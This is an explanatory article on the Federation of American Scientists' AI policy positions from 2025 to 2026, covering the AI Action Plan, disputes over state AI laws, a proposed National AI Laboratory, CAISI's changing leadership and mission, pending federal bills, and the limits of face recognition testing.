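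Stephenson gave his own view of the plan in a Bluesky thread on 25 July. He welcomed its broad research agenda, which included interpretability, robustness (whether a model keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and controllability. He also liked its support for an "evaluation ecosystem", meaning the people, methods and facilities needed to test models. Under the heading "The Bad", he criticised its approach to state laws.

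Three days later the Federation of American Scientists published a longer response, *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Stephenson's author page lists this institutional post, which overlaps closely with his thread. FAS called the plan's attention to interpretability "a promising step" and referred readers to its March comment for a way to carry it out. It also welcomed the plan's support for focused research organisations, temporary or specialised teams that tackle a defined scientific problem too large for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. FAS had promoted the model since 2020 and believed this was the US government's first explicit endorsement of it.

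FAS's broadest reservation was that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". FAS pointed to deep cuts in budgets and staff across the government.

FAS also objected to the plan's instruction to remove climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It argued that biased systems can harm people in health care, housing and hiring. It also cited bias against rural communities, an example that might appeal to Republicans. It argued that managing AI's environmental effects was part of building AI infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still measure both problems, but they would have one less reason to do so.

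The plan would also have the federal government buy models only from developers who keep them free from "top-down ideological bias". FAS replied that such a model has no standard definition. Developers influence a model's answers when they choose its training data, adjust it for particular uses and write its standing instructions, and they cannot fully predict the effects. An agency could therefore apply the rule badly or abuse it. FAS wanted more transparency and explainability instead. Developers can already be transparent about those choices, but according to the interpretability memo, nobody could yet rank models by how well people understand them.

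### The dispute over state laws

Legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 550 AI bills in 2025, according to the fellow who wrote the Federation of American Scientists memo on state grants. Republicans in Congress tried to use the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, to stop states from regulating AI. The proposal began as a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. A later Senate version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive federal broadband money.

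Supporters argued that AI crosses state lines, so developers should not have to follow different rules in each state. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* made this case, and American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* described the worry that conflicting laws would raise costs and slow deployment. Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* argued that state experiments work best when their effects stay within the state. If a company changes its model everywhere to satisfy California, the change also affects people in Texas, whose legislature never passed the rule.

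The Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged senators on 25 June to reject the broadband condition. It accepted that a well-designed federal framework might eventually be the right answer, but objected to cancelling state rules before Congress had written federal ones, because this would leave a "dangerous vacuum" and reduce public trust. It also argued that states can try out policies and adapt them to local needs. Stephenson made the same point about timing in his July thread.

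This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to override state laws without replacing them, but it does not answer the argument about California, because a rule that affects the whole country is no longer a local experiment. FAS's own collection also supported part of the other side's case. The fellow writing about state grants complained that state rules sometimes contradicted one another, but proposed fixing this with federal money and shared guidance. American Action Forum agreed that the plan's success would depend partly on Congress creating a national framework.

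On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Center for American Progress. FAS was one of the provision's many opponents. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* credits the removal to advocates for states' rights and children's online safety, among others. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) called the vote a clear rejection but argued that pressure to centralise power over AI would persist.

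Three weeks later, the AI Action Plan proposed restricting federal AI money to states whose rules "hinder the effectiveness" of that funding. FAS objected that this standard was unclear and would let the administration block state rules at its discretion. The administration went further in December 2025 with an executive order that, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), set up a process to identify state AI policies for possible challenge and linked it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state laws.

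In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but let states keep their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and public services. This came closer to what FAS had said it might accept because it would at least create a federal standard, though its quality would depend on what Congress put in it.

### What the plan included, and what agencies did

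FAS wrote that the plan's proposed toolbox for buying AI closely mirrored a recommendation in its March comment, and that the plan's proposals on scientific datasets and materials discovery echoed FAS's earlier ideas. Other groups had asked for many of the same things, so the overlap does not prove that FAS influenced the plan.

| FAS request in March 2025 | Outcome | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
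| Make AISI a pillar of AI policy | Partly adopted | A prominent testing role for CAISI, under its new mission |
| Early warnings of dangerous abilities | Partly adopted | Government tests for national security risks, but no confidential reporting system for developers |
| Biology testing programme | Partly adopted | Biosecurity measures and testing, but no Energy Department sandbox |
| AI incident reporting hub | Partly adopted | Sharing of security threats and planning for incidents, but no general hub |
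| National explainability initiative | Partly adopted | Priority for interpretability research, without the full initiative |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Absent | No safe harbor |
| Easier government purchasing of AI | Adopted | A purchasing toolbox led by the General Services Administration |
| Scientific datasets and AI for materials discovery | Adopted | Support for both |
| Full NAIRR programme | Partly adopted | Support for expanding access, but no request for Congress to authorize it |
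| NIST Foundation | Absent | No equivalent |
| Standard measures of AI's energy use | Absent | Removal of climate change from NIST's risk framework |

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The center could not verify the other 33, but these are not necessarily failures, since some may involve secret work. Agencies made the most progress where they only had to publish something and less where they needed money from Congress or agreement from others, which fits FAS's warning about resources.

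Testing was among the more active areas. CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With its British counterpart, it had also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The office could therefore still test advanced models after its mission changed, but these evaluations provide less evidence about its scrutiny of American developers. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used the results.

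NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The National Science Foundation had announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, similar to the automated laboratories FAS had requested. The purchasing toolbox was operating, but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including the one that runs the toolbox, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide system to enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The Wilson Center did not discuss interpretability, the first item FAS had praised in the plan.

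## 2026: a proposed national AI laboratory, and a turn to fairness and public trust

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warned in July 2025 that the AI Action Plan would remain an aspiration without money and staff. On 5 February 2026 it published a policy memo, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, that proposed a way to find some of that staff. The Commerce Department would sponsor a new research centre, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), that could hire AI specialists on terms the department cannot offer.

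FAS lists the memo on Stephenson's author page. The memo's summary also appears on the FAS page for David W. Jacobs, a University of Maryland computer scientist who was a visiting scholar there. The two probably wrote it together, perhaps with others, so its arguments are probably not Stephenson's alone.

### What NAIL would do, and who would work there

By FAS's count, nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce. The plan expects the department to develop ways to test AI models, find security risks, support interpretability research, recruit leading researchers and promote exports. FAS doubted that Commerce could hire the people to do this. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Some also own shares in private companies, which makes it harder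 for the government to employ them.

NAIL would avoid the cap by being a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A federal agency sponsors an FFRDC and pays for its work, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it and employs the staff, so civil service pay rules do not apply. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, for example, and had the laboratory build and operate it. Commerce already sponsors one small FFRDC for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE.

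FAS gave NAIL four tasks:

- advance the science of AI, especially the measurement of what models can do;
- develop the test methods and benchmarks on which international standards would rest;
- find and reduce security risks in American and foreign models;
- advise Commerce on export promotion, export controls and trade negotiations.

FAS wanted tests that predict how a model will perform on real tasks, since a high benchmark score is of little use to a hospital if the model fails with patients. NAIL's security work would cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hidden back doors, leaks of private data and attempts to corrupt training data. Most of this work would need no secret information, but some staff would need security clearances, for example to check whether a model could reveal classified material. NAIL would also keep people ready to respond quickly to urgent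 concerns about new models.

Researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on models that companies have already trained, for a few million dollars a year in computing. Building large models can cost hundreds of millions, and FAS did not propose that NAIL do so. Using existing models makes the laboratory affordable but dependent on companies for access. FAS did not propose giving NAIL the power to obtain unreleased models, so a company could refuse it as easily as it can refuse CAISI.

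The fourth task fits less well with the other three. FAS repeated its March 2025 argument that testing makes American models easier to sell abroad, which is often true. But suppose NAIL found that a leading American model leaked users' data. The officials who approve and pay for NAIL's work would belong to the same department that was trying to sell that model abroad.

### What it would cost

FAS described two versions of the laboratory. The smaller one, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would be a prototype that could not do everything Commerce needs but could start sooner and show whether the idea works. FAS gave no budget for the full laboratory, but compared it with the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. The obvious alternative is "CAISI+", an enlarged CAISI that a fellowship memo proposed in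 June 2025.

| Option | Staff | Cost per year | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACK | Dozens | A few tens of millions of dollars | Outside operator |
| Full NAIL, if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | About 700 | About $130 million | Outside operator |
| CAISI+ | 80 to 150 technical staff | $67 million to $155 million | Commerce Department |

The comparison with the Software Engineering Institute is a problem for FAS's argument about pay. Dividing $130 million by 700 people gives about $186,000 each, which has to cover computing, offices and travel as well as salaries. The federal pay cap for most employees is a little under $200,000, so a laboratory with those proportions could not afford to match industry salaries even though it would be legally free to do so. CAISI+ would have had roughly $800,000 to $1 million for each technical employee, though much of that would have gone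 on other costs. To compete for senior researchers, NAIL needs either far fewer than 700 people or far more than $130 million.

FAS's partial answer was that some researchers would accept less money for more freedom. It pointed to people leaving industry for universities, despite much lower salaries, because companies restrict what they can study and publish. At NAIL, they could work on basic questions about advanced models, publish the results and serve the public. That might well attract good people, but it depends on the sponsor letting them publish, which looked less certain after CAISI's experience later in 2026.

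### How soon it could have opened

Commerce cannot simply announce an FFRDC. Federal purchasing rules set several tests, and the department would have to show that:

- no existing organisation can meet the need effectively;
- the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the FFRDC's work;
- funding will be reasonably steady;
- the operator will be autonomous, serve the public interest and have no conflict of interest.

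FAS thought NAIL could pass. Many FFRDCs work on AI, but the Software Engineering Institute serves the Defense Department, Commerce's existing centre concentrates on cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI for scientific discovery. None has the job of testing advanced models for Commerce. A sceptical budget official might reply that widening the existing centre's job would be quicker than creating a second centre. FAS relied on CAISI, which would oversee the laboratory, to provide the government expertise.

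The department must also publish at least three notices over 90 days, describing the planned centre and inviting comments. The White House budget office must review the plan. Commerce then chooses an operator and signs a renewable sponsoring agreement of up to five years.

The cybersecurity centre's first notice appeared on 22 April 2013, and MITRE won the contract 17 months later, on 24 September 2014. If Commerce had given notice for NAIL on the day FAS published its memo, the 90 days would have ended on 6 May 2026. At the cybersecurity centre's pace, the contract would have followed in early July 2027, and the operator would still have had to hire researchers and arrange computing. FAS also cited a Homeland Security centre as evidence that the process can take as little as 12 months, which would have put the contract in February 2027. Either way, the first models NAIL tested would have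 been at least a year newer than those its planners had in mind.

Commerce does not appear to have given notice by early December 2026. If it gave notice that month and the process took 17 months, as in the precedent, the contract would come in May 2028, after the two-year deadline FAS suggested.

### A new laboratory or a bigger CAISI

Commerce could expand CAISI without any of those notices. CAISI already has agreements with developers, and Congress could enlarge it through the next spending bill. FAS objected that federal hiring rules would still slow recruitment and limit pay, so it presented CAISI and NAIL as partners. CAISI would coordinate standards inside the government and supervise NAIL, which would do the large-scale technical work. The NIST Foundation, which FAS had proposed earlier, would bring in private money.

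Under this arrangement, NAIL cannot replace a weak CAISI, a consequence that FAS did not discuss. The rules require the government to be able to judge an FFRDC's work, and a department that let CAISI run down would lose the people who could do that. If money is short, it probably makes sense to strengthen CAISI first and start with something like TACK.

FAS acknowledged that critics have found "mission creep" at other FFRDCs, with centres gradually taking on work outside their purpose, and that agencies have sometimes renewed contracts without being open about the decision or looking properly at alternatives. The Energy Department responded to concerns about its own laboratories with closer oversight, which brought complaints of micromanagement. FAS cited experts who thought the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should achieve and leave it to decide how. That is good advice for a laboratory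 with a narrow purpose, but NAIL would begin with four broad tasks, and FAS also wanted it to help write purchasing guidelines, assess international competition and support workforce training. With a mission this broad, it would be hard to tell when the laboratory had strayed from it.

### CAISI's year without a settled leader

In January, the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as a hub of technical expertise that tested the most advanced American and foreign models. By the end of the year, it was less clear who directed that work or who would see the results.

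The trouble began with the director's job. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*), so he probably knew more than most candidates about how FFRDCs work. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that a permanent director would follow within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs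 in November.

CAISI's role in testing changed too. The executive order of June 2026 assigned its classified cyber tests to the Treasury and two security agencies. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the National Security Agency's expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

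By November the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages AI work at FAS, told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be able to make policy in the public interest.

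The White House was also building up its own role. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of its AI work and of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

NAIL might have withstood all this somewhat better. Its director would have worked for the operator, so Commerce could not have removed that person within days of changing its mind, and a five-year agreement is harder to undo than an instruction to staff. But NAIL would have taken on projects at the request of federal agencies, with Commerce's approval. An administration that wanted fewer public findings could have written limits on publication into the contract or commissioned other work. FAS's promise that researchers could publish therefore needed a guarantee in the sponsoring agreement, and FAS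 did not propose one.

### What the December bills would give Commerce

While CAISI was losing some of its independence, members of Congress were proposing much greater powers for its parent department, Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator inside the department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

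Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.

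All three go well beyond the laboratory FAS proposed in February, which would advise and measure. They would also worsen the staff shortage that FAS described. A voluntary testing office can admit that it did not have time to examine a model, but a regulator that blocks a product worth billions of dollars has to defend its decision, possibly in court, against a company with many more specialists. NAIL could supply the evidence, but a federal official would have to make the decision. The regulator would also need to be independent of the export promotion that FAS wanted NAIL to support.

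### When a tool scores well and people still misuse it

In May 2026 FAS published *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a long report on a technology that NIST has tested for many years. It is another institutional text that appears on Stephenson's author page, and its summary is also on the page of Jacobs, whose field is computer vision.

Facial recognition systems do very well in tests on clear photographs, but their performance falls quickly when the photographs get worse. In one NIST test, which compares pairs of clear, front-facing photographs, the best system of early 2025 missed about one true match in 800 when set to wrongly match two strangers about once in 33,000 attempts. The best system at matching police mugshots missed about one match in 500. When the same system had to compare a picture from a kiosk camera with a collection of visa photographs,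 it missed about one in 30. Matches from surveillance footage can send someone to jail, but the tests are least informative about them, because the footage is often much worse than kiosk pictures and nobody has a large collection of it with known identities on which to measure the errors.

Average error rates also hide differences between groups. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe. FAS was careful with these figures because NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in other ways. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that the gap between racial groups was closer to 1.5 times in practice.

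Even a perfect benchmark of face recognition software would not predict how people use it. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. A face recognition system had suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a partly covered face, and police then steered the victim towards identifying him. In another case, detectives got no result from a poor image of a suspect who they thought looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. As of March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors. The ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* counts at least 14.

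FAS gave several reasons to doubt the usual remedy, which is to have a person check each match. The software tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. People are worse at recognising faces of other races, so they may repeat the software's bias. They also tend to trust a computer's answer. In some studies, the software was more accurate alone than when combined with human judgement. New York's police department has a specialist unit that reviews matches and treats them only as leads, yet the department's officers still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

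FAS therefore wanted rules for users as well as tests for software. Police would have to use images that met a minimum quality, have trained staff, record every search and find other evidence before making an arrest. Defendants would learn when face recognition was used in their case. Legislators could require a warrant or ban some uses. FAS also asked for NIST tests that use realistic images, and for software that warns investigators when an image is too poor to trust.

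The report also contains some of the best evidence for the kind of public testing FAS wanted from NAIL. NIST had tested successive versions of the same companies' products, so FAS could compare them over time. Some companies had greatly reduced the gap between demographic groups within two or three years, while others had not. The company scientist who disputed the size of the gap said NIST's evaluations had helped his firm find and reduce such differences. Because NIST published its results, customers and rivals could see them too.

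The report calls for a broader evaluation than the NAIL memo does. NAIL's tests were meant to predict how a model performs on real tasks, but the police cases show that performance also depends on the picture an officer chooses, the cutoff for declaring a match and what happens after the match. An evaluator who wanted to predict wrongful arrests would therefore have to study how police use the model.

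Three more publications on Stephenson's page date from the same period. On 11 June the Federation of American Scientists published *SOURCE CODE*, an agenda for trust and fairness in AI covering health care, government benefits, rural access, education and worker protections. A short article three days earlier offered ten ways to start and claimed that Americans would trust AI more if policies ensured fairness. In March 2025 FAS had argued for testing and transparency mainly as ways to earn the trust that adoption requires. The new agenda made fair treatment central to that argument, which makes the agenda more relevant to people who never chose to use an AI system, such as someone whose benefits an agency cuts off by mistake.

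*Converging Risks*, a report on AI and global security, had appeared on 20 May. FAS advised policymakers to state their assumptions openly and build institutions that can change course as evidence comes in, because nobody can predict AI's development precisely. Stephenson had been interested in the military side of AI since at least April 2025, when he announced the talk on nuclear command. The fellowship memo on nuclear systems from that June and the face recognition report both recommended that tests include the people who use a system.
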